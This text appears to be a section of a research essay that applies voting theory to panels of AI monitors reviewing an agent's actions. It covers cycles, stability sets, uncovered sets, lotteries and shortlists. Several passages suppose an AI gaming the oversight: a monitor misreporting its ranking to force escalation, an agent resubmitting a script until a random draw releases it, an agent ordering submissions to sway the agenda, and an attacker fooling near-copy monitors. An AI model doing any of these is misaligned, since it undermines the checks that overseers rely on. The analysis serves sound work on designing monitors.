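None of this makes the verdicts more accurate. Kohli's judges were unanimously wrong on 29 items. If four near-copies on the panel of nine overlook the same danger and rank release first, release remains stable even if the other five find it. An attacker who fools the shared model gains all four votes.

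Agreement between near-copies thus makes verdicts stable without making them more reliable. Monitors that fail independently would catch more errors, as Kohli's simulation suggests, but their rankings can differ in ways that produce a cycle.

This trade-off is milder when monitors share the same priorities and differ only in their mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors has a 70% chance of returning the correct ranking of three verdicts and a 6% chance of returning each of the other five. If their errors are independent, the panel cycles 1.6% of the time. The result of Tsetlin and colleagues implies that this probability approaches zero as such a panel grows, because in each comparison most monitors favour the correct side. Conflicting priorities can keep producing cycles however large the panel is. A designer who wants independent checks for the same danger can therefore vary the models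 and the evidence they see while giving them the same ranking criteria.

### Measuring cycles in AI panels

No published study appears to have measured how often a panel of language models cycles. Pokharel and colleagues review research on inconsistent comparisons, but that research is about cycles in individual judges' preferences. Kohli's judges each gave one answer per item, and the models in Li and Hai's study voted only to approve or reject. Neither kind of vote shows how a monitor ranks three or more verdicts.

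A direct test would use a fixed list of verdicts and a fixed panel of monitors with the instructions they would have in practice. Each monitor would rank the whole list for each action in a large sample of real agent actions, without seeing the other rankings. Researchers could then use the same data to calculate how often the core is empty under every quota. They would have to choose the panel and the list before seeing the results, because searching many combinations for a cycle would repeat the problem with the 51 subjects.

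The sample should include routine requests in their usual proportion, with separate results for contested ones. It also has to be large, because even if 300 independent cases produce no cycle, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 3,000 at the same level would take about 9,000 such cases.

Researchers could measure the effect of correlation by shuffling the data so that each monitor's ranking comes from a different case. This would preserve each monitor's general habits but remove any agreement that depends on the particular case. They could then compare how often cycles occur in the shuffled and original data. Running the monitors more than once on some cases would show how much their rankings vary by chance, and having experts label the best verdict would show how often stable verdicts are wrong.

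Comparing every pair in a long list of edits may be impractical. Pokharel and colleagues show that a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate how often three options form a cycle in one judge's choices. The same method would work for a panel's majority decisions if all monitors compared the same pairs. Twenty edits make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. If each pair has a 50% chance of selection, the sample will include all three pairs for about 140 sets, and the share of these that cycle is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole list.

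## What a panel can do when no verdict is stable

A designer who doesn't want higher quotas or a vetoer has to decide what the panel does when every verdict loses to another. In the customer records case, monitor 1 ranks release first, edit second and halt last. Monitor 2's order is edit, halt, release, and monitor 3's is halt, release, edit. Several procedures turn these rankings into a verdict, but which verdict results and who is in control depend on the procedure.

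### Votes in a fixed order

When monitors vote on two verdicts at a time, whoever sets the order chooses the result, whether the monitors vote honestly or plan ahead. Suppose release meets edit first, and the winner meets halt. Monitors that plan ahead can work out that release would lose to halt and edit would beat it, so the first vote is in effect a choice between halt and edit. Monitor 1 prefers release to edit, but it votes for edit to avoid halt, and edit wins.

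| First vote | Waits for the second vote | Winner if monitors vote honestly | Winner if monitors plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| release or edit | halt | halt | edit |
| edit or halt | release | release | halt |
| halt or release | edit | edit | release |

In each column, every verdict wins under some order. A designer who wants cyclic cases to end in a halt needs to know whether the monitors plan ahead when they vote, because if they do, saving halt for last produces edit instead.

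On longer lists, honest voting can even end in a verdict when every monitor prefers the same alternative. Suppose the panel can also release the script after a pointless hour's wait, which each monitor ranks just below immediate release. The panel first compares release with halt, then the winner with edit, and then the winner of that vote with the wait. Halt wins the first vote, edit the second and the wait the third, although all three monitors prefer release to the wait. If the monitors took later votes into account, they would choose halt instead.

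A panel could let procedure decide. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) that legislatures reach lasting decisions partly because their rules limit which proposals can compete. He called the result a *structure-induced equilibrium*, meaning an option that no permitted motion defeats, even if a majority prefers something else.

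The three monitors that set the severity and scope of a restriction can reach a stable verdict if each motion may change severity or scope but not both. Their favourites, with severity listed first, are (2, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 8). The median in each dimension gives (5, 2). A majority prefers (3, 3), but a motion for it would change both numbers, so it isn't allowed. No change of severity from (5, 2) gets two votes, because monitor 3 already has the severity it wants and the other two want to move it in opposite directions. A change of scope fails too, because monitors 1 and 2 already have the scope they want.

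Riker objected in 1980 that people who lose under a rule will try to change the rule. Suppose the customer records panel may halt a script only after it has adopted an edit, so that it tries a repair first. The panel can then never move directly from release to halt, so release is stable, but monitors 2 and 3 prefer halt to release and would vote to abolish the rule. If the panel could choose among three such rules, each protecting a different verdict, its members would rank the rules as they rank the verdicts, and their votes would cycle again.

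Riker's objection is weaker for AI panels because a designer normally fixes their rules and the monitors can't vote on them. The designer still has to settle the dispute over the rules, but can do so before seeing any case. The agent under review should have no influence over the order, for instance by submitting different versions of a script in a particular sequence.

### Defaults and human tie-breakers

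A panel can also apply a default whenever it finds no stable verdict. If the default is halt, monitor 3 gets its first choice in every case like this one. Or the panel can keep voting until a deadline and apply the verdict then in force, which is the one set by the last motion to pass. If that verdict is edit just before the deadline, the panel will switch to release if someone proposes it, and there will be no time left for a vote in which halt would beat release. Monitors therefore gain by holding back their motions until the end.

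For verdicts on a plane, a milder default gives the current verdict an advantage. *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model* (Tovey, 1992) studies majority voting by members who support a change only if it brings the verdict closer to their favourites by more than a fixed distance. If that distance exceeds the radius of the yolk, a stable verdict exists. If it exceeds twice the radius, the panel also never cycles and stops after a limited number of changes.

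In the severity and scope example, the radius is about 1.9, so a minimum gain of 2 points guarantees a stable verdict. With a minimum gain of 5, a panel that starts at (10, 8) stops after at most four changes. But a panel that ignores every gain of less than 5 on a scale of 10 will leave many poor verdicts in place. Requiring amendments to be large doesn't work as well, because Tovey shows that majorities can still cycle among distant options on an unbounded plane.

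Many designs escalate to a human when the monitors can't settle a case. That human is a vetoer only if no coalition can win without them. If the human only resolves cycles, monitors 1 and 2 can still win by themselves, so the human is a tie-breaker. If the panel may reopen the case, a majority can overturn the human's choice, as it can any other default. If the human's decision is final, the human alone decides the cases in which the panel cycles, but has no control over the others.

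This arrangement gives monitors a reason to create cycles. Suppose monitor 2 really ranks edit first, release second and halt last. Release then beats both other verdicts, and the case never reaches the human. By reporting halt second and release last, monitor 2 can produce the original cycle and send the case to the human. It prefers this outcome to release if the human picks edit, but not if the human picks halt.

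Adding a tie-breaker can also make cycles possible. Four monitors with a quota of three have a Nakamura number of 4, so they always have a stable verdict when there are three to choose from. If a human decides whenever they split two to two, any two monitors can win with the human's support. The panel then has the same winning coalitions as a five-member majority panel. Its Nakamura number falls to 3, so a stable verdict is guaranteed only when there are two to choose from.

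### Looking one vote ahead

Rubinstein's *stability set* is defined for monitors that look one vote ahead. Such a monitor will not vote to replace verdict x with verdict y if some verdict z beats y and the monitor ranks z below x. The stability set contains every verdict that no winning coalition of these monitors would vote to replace.

In the customer records case, it contains all three verdicts. Suppose edit is in force. Monitors 1 and 3 prefer release, but halt beats release. Monitor 1 ranks halt below edit, so it votes to keep edit. For the same reason, monitor 2 blocks a move from halt to edit, and monitor 3 blocks a move from release to halt. The panel keeps the verdict it starts with, so whoever chooses the starting verdict controls the outcome.

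Rubinstein proved that the stability set is never empty if the list of verdicts is finite, the rankings have no ties, and two opposing coalitions can't both win. His proof starts with a verdict that loses to the fewest others.

1. Suppose y beats x. Some verdict z must then beat y without beating x. Otherwise, every verdict that beats y would also beat x, and since y beats x as well, y would lose to fewer verdicts than x does.
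2. Since z doesn't beat x, the members of the coalition that wants to move to y can't all prefer z to x. At least one of them ranks z below x.
3. That member refuses to leave x for y. The same argument applies to every verdict that beats x, so x is in the stability set.

This proof covers majority rule with an odd panel and every other proper rule, and it places no limit on the number of verdicts. Ties weaken the result, because a monitor that is indifferent between x and z has no reason to refuse. The following five monitors decide by majority:

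| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Monitor 4 | Monitor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | edit | delay | escalate | halt | release |
| Tied for second | release, delay | edit, escalate | delay, halt | escalate, release | halt, edit |
| Fourth choice | escalate | halt | release | edit | delay |
| Last choice | halt | release | edit | delay | escalate |

Release beats edit with the votes of monitors 3, 4 and 5. Only halt beats release, and none of these three monitors ranks halt below edit, so none of them refuses to move from edit to release. The same reasoning applies to the other four steps around the circle, so the stability set is empty.

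Le Breton and Salles (1990), in *The stability set of voting games*, work out when the stability set is nonempty for other voting rules. According to *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, they give a sufficient condition in terms of the Nakamura number, which Martin and Merlin later weakened. Andjiga and Moyouwou then found a necessary and sufficient condition. Le Breton and Salles also show that with infinitely many options and continuous preferences, every preference profile has others arbitrarily close to it with a nonempty stability set.

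Even when the stability set isn't empty, it may contain a verdict that everyone would trade for another. Suppose three monitors decide by majority and have these rankings:

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | release | escalate | edit |
| Second choice | edit | release | delay |
| Third choice | delay | delay | halt |
| Fourth choice | halt | halt | escalate |
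| Last choice | escalate | edit | release |

All three monitors prefer delay to halt. But edit and release both beat delay, so the panel could move from delay to either one. Monitor 2 ranks edit last and monitor 3 ranks release last, so both refuse to leave halt for delay. Moves from halt to edit or release fail for similar reasons, so halt is in the stability set.

The monitors' caution makes little sense here, because edit and release also beat halt. Staying at halt doesn't protect monitor 2 from edit or monitor 3 from release. Rubinstein acknowledges this weakness and suggests that the stability set suits a system with two houses, in which the first decides whether to replace x with y and the second may then change y once more. A designer could build this with two panels that have the same set of rankings and vote once each. If a panel can reopen a case repeatedly, its members have more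 to consider than the next vote.

*A core of voting games with improved foresight*, by Diffo Lambo, Tchantcho and Moulen, reports that if voters look far enough ahead, some option always survives, even with ties. But it also shows that the set of surviving options can be unduly large, so looking further ahead doesn't settle what the panel will do. The paper reduces the set by assuming that later voters look ahead as well.

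*Committees with Farsighted Voters* (Anesi 2006) models members who vote repeatedly on the same options. Anesi finds that an option can be the lasting result of an equilibrium if and only if it belongs to some von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set. A cycle of three has no such set, and neither did the cycle of five. By Anesi's result, none of the three verdicts would last, whereas by Rubinstein's, any of them would. The monitors would also have to know one another's rankings to reason in either way.

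### The uncovered set

A panel can also drop the verdicts that are clearly worse than some other verdict and choose among the rest. Under majority rule with no tied votes, verdict x *covers* verdict y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The *uncovered set* contains the verdicts that no other verdict covers.

In the customer records case, release beats edit but doesn't cover it, because edit beats halt and release doesn't. The same is true of the other two pairs, so all three verdicts are uncovered. Suppose we add a fourth verdict, release after a pointless wait. Release covers it, because release beats both the new verdict and edit, the only verdict that the new one beats. The uncovered set is still release, edit and halt.

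The uncovered set excludes the verdict that honest voting in a badly chosen order could select. Tovey cites Miller's 1980 result that strategic majority voting ends in the uncovered set under a variety of agendas. Whoever sets the order can then choose among the uncovered verdicts but can't get the panel to adopt a covered one.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes the uncovered set as an attractive majority-based method that satisfies a standard consistency condition. If the method selects a verdict from each of two lists, it also selects that verdict from the combined list. This would help a panel that reviews free-form edits in batches. However, a selected verdict can drop out when the list gets shorter. Release is uncovered among the three verdicts, but if edit is removed, halt covers release.

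### Lotteries

A panel can also choose at random. A *maximal lottery* assigns a probability to each verdict so that no verdict or other lottery beats it in the expected vote. To compare a lottery with a verdict, we take the margin by which each possible draw would win or lose against that verdict, then average these margins, weighted by the probability of each draw. For a maximal lottery, this average is not negative against any verdict.

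For the three monitors, the maximal lottery gives each verdict a probability of one-third. Against release, halt wins by one vote, edit loses by one vote, and release ties, so the lottery's average margin is zero. Its average margin is also zero against edit and against halt. If release had a higher probability than edit, halt would beat the lottery on average. Anesi (2010), in *A New Old Solution for Weak Tournaments*, refers to a related game that Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton introduced in 1993. Two players each pick an option, and the player whose option beats the other's wins, so on this cycle the game is the same as rock, paper, scissors.

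The probabilities change if the majorities have different sizes. Suppose that, of nine monitors, four have monitor 1's ranking, two have monitor 2's and three have monitor 3's. Release then beats edit by 7 to 2, edit beats halt by 6 to 3, and halt beats release by 5 to 4. In a cycle of three, each verdict's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so release gets 3/9, edit 1/9 and halt 5/9. Although more monitors rank release first, halt is the most likely verdict because the margin between release and edit is the largest.

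No monitor or agenda-setter controls the draw, but its result isn't stable, so the panel has to treat it as final. Identical requests can also receive different verdicts, which makes the panel hard to audit. An agent allowed to resubmit a script after an unfavourable draw has a 70% chance of getting it released within three tries. The software could prevent this by storing the first draw and applying it to every later version of the request, but it would have to recognise when two requests are essentially the same.

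### A shortlist instead of one verdict

If a human will make the final choice, the panel can return a shortlist of verdicts. A shortlist is a *Condorcet winning set* if, for each verdict left out, fewer than half the monitors prefer that verdict to everything on the list. The monitors can have different favourites on the shortlist.

In the customer records case, any two verdicts form such a set. If the shortlist is release and edit, only monitor 3 prefers halt to both. If it is edit and halt, only monitor 1 prefers release to both. If it is halt and release, only monitor 2 prefers edit to both. A shortlist of one verdict fails because no single verdict is stable.

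Researchers don't yet know whether every profile has a shortlist of three or four options that works. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) traces the question to Elkind and colleagues, who proved in 2015 that two options aren't always enough and that the length needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of options. Charikar and colleagues proved in 2025 that six are always enough, whatever the number of options or voters. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced this to five.

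Song and colleagues prove that for any number β from 0 to 1, there is a shortlist of k options such that the share of voters who prefer any given outside option to all of them is less than

β + (1 − β)ᵏ.

With k = 5, the smallest value of this expression is about 0.465, at β ≈ 0.33. That is less than one-half, so five options are enough. With k = 4, the smallest value is about 0.527, so the proof doesn't work for four options.

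The shortlist can be even shorter when there are few possible verdicts. Zilberstein and colleagues wrote an optimisation program that searches for the rankings under which the best shortlist is weakest. It represents the electorate by the share of voters who hold each ranking, so its results apply to panels of any size. They used it to show that a shortlist of three is enough whenever there are fewer than nine options in total.

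The program also confirmed, for fewer than nine options, a conjecture by Charikar and colleagues about higher quotas. Under the conjecture, there is always a shortlist of k options such that at most 2/(k + 1) of the voters prefer the same outside option to everything on it. For k = 2, this share is two-thirds. So if a panel has at most eight possible verdicts and needs more than two-thirds of its votes to change one, it can always find two verdicts that no winning coalition would reject in favour of the same third one. This includes the five monitors with a quota of four and five rotated rankings, who have no single stable verdict.

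With a shortlist, the human makes the final choice, and a majority of monitors may still object to it. If the human picks edit from a shortlist of release and edit, monitors 1 and 3 would have preferred release. Whoever chooses among the possible shortlists also has some power, because leaving out halt prevents the human from stopping the script. A designer can avoid this by always adding halt. A Condorcet winning set remains one when verdicts are added, since a monitor that prefers an outside verdict to everything on the longer list also prefers it to everything on the shorter one.

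A stricter requirement would be that, for every verdict left out, the shortlist contains a single verdict that a majority prefers to it. Song and colleagues note that no fixed length is enough to guarantee this. If 49% support is enough, a fixed length does exist, but the best bound they cite is 3,927 verdicts.

### Experiments with language models

Designers of systems with several language models usually choose between voting and discussion by comparing accuracy. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven decision methods for debating models, including majority voting and unanimous consensus, and kept the rest of the debate the same. Voting methods improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, and consensus methods improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. Adding agents improved the results, but adding rounds of discussion before a vote made them worse.

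In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li tried to separate the effects of debate and voting. On seven benchmarks, majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that people usually credit to debate. They explain this with a model in which agents revise their beliefs after reading one another's answers, but these revisions don't raise the expected probability of a correct answer.

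These results are useful for choosing a procedure when the monitors share a goal but disagree about facts. They don't test stability, because accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't show whether a winning coalition would prefer a different verdict. In the customer records case, the monitors agree about what the script does but disagree about what matters most. A consensus procedure can return a verdict there only if at least one monitor gives up its first choice, and higher accuracy on exam questions is no evidence that the right monitor would do so.
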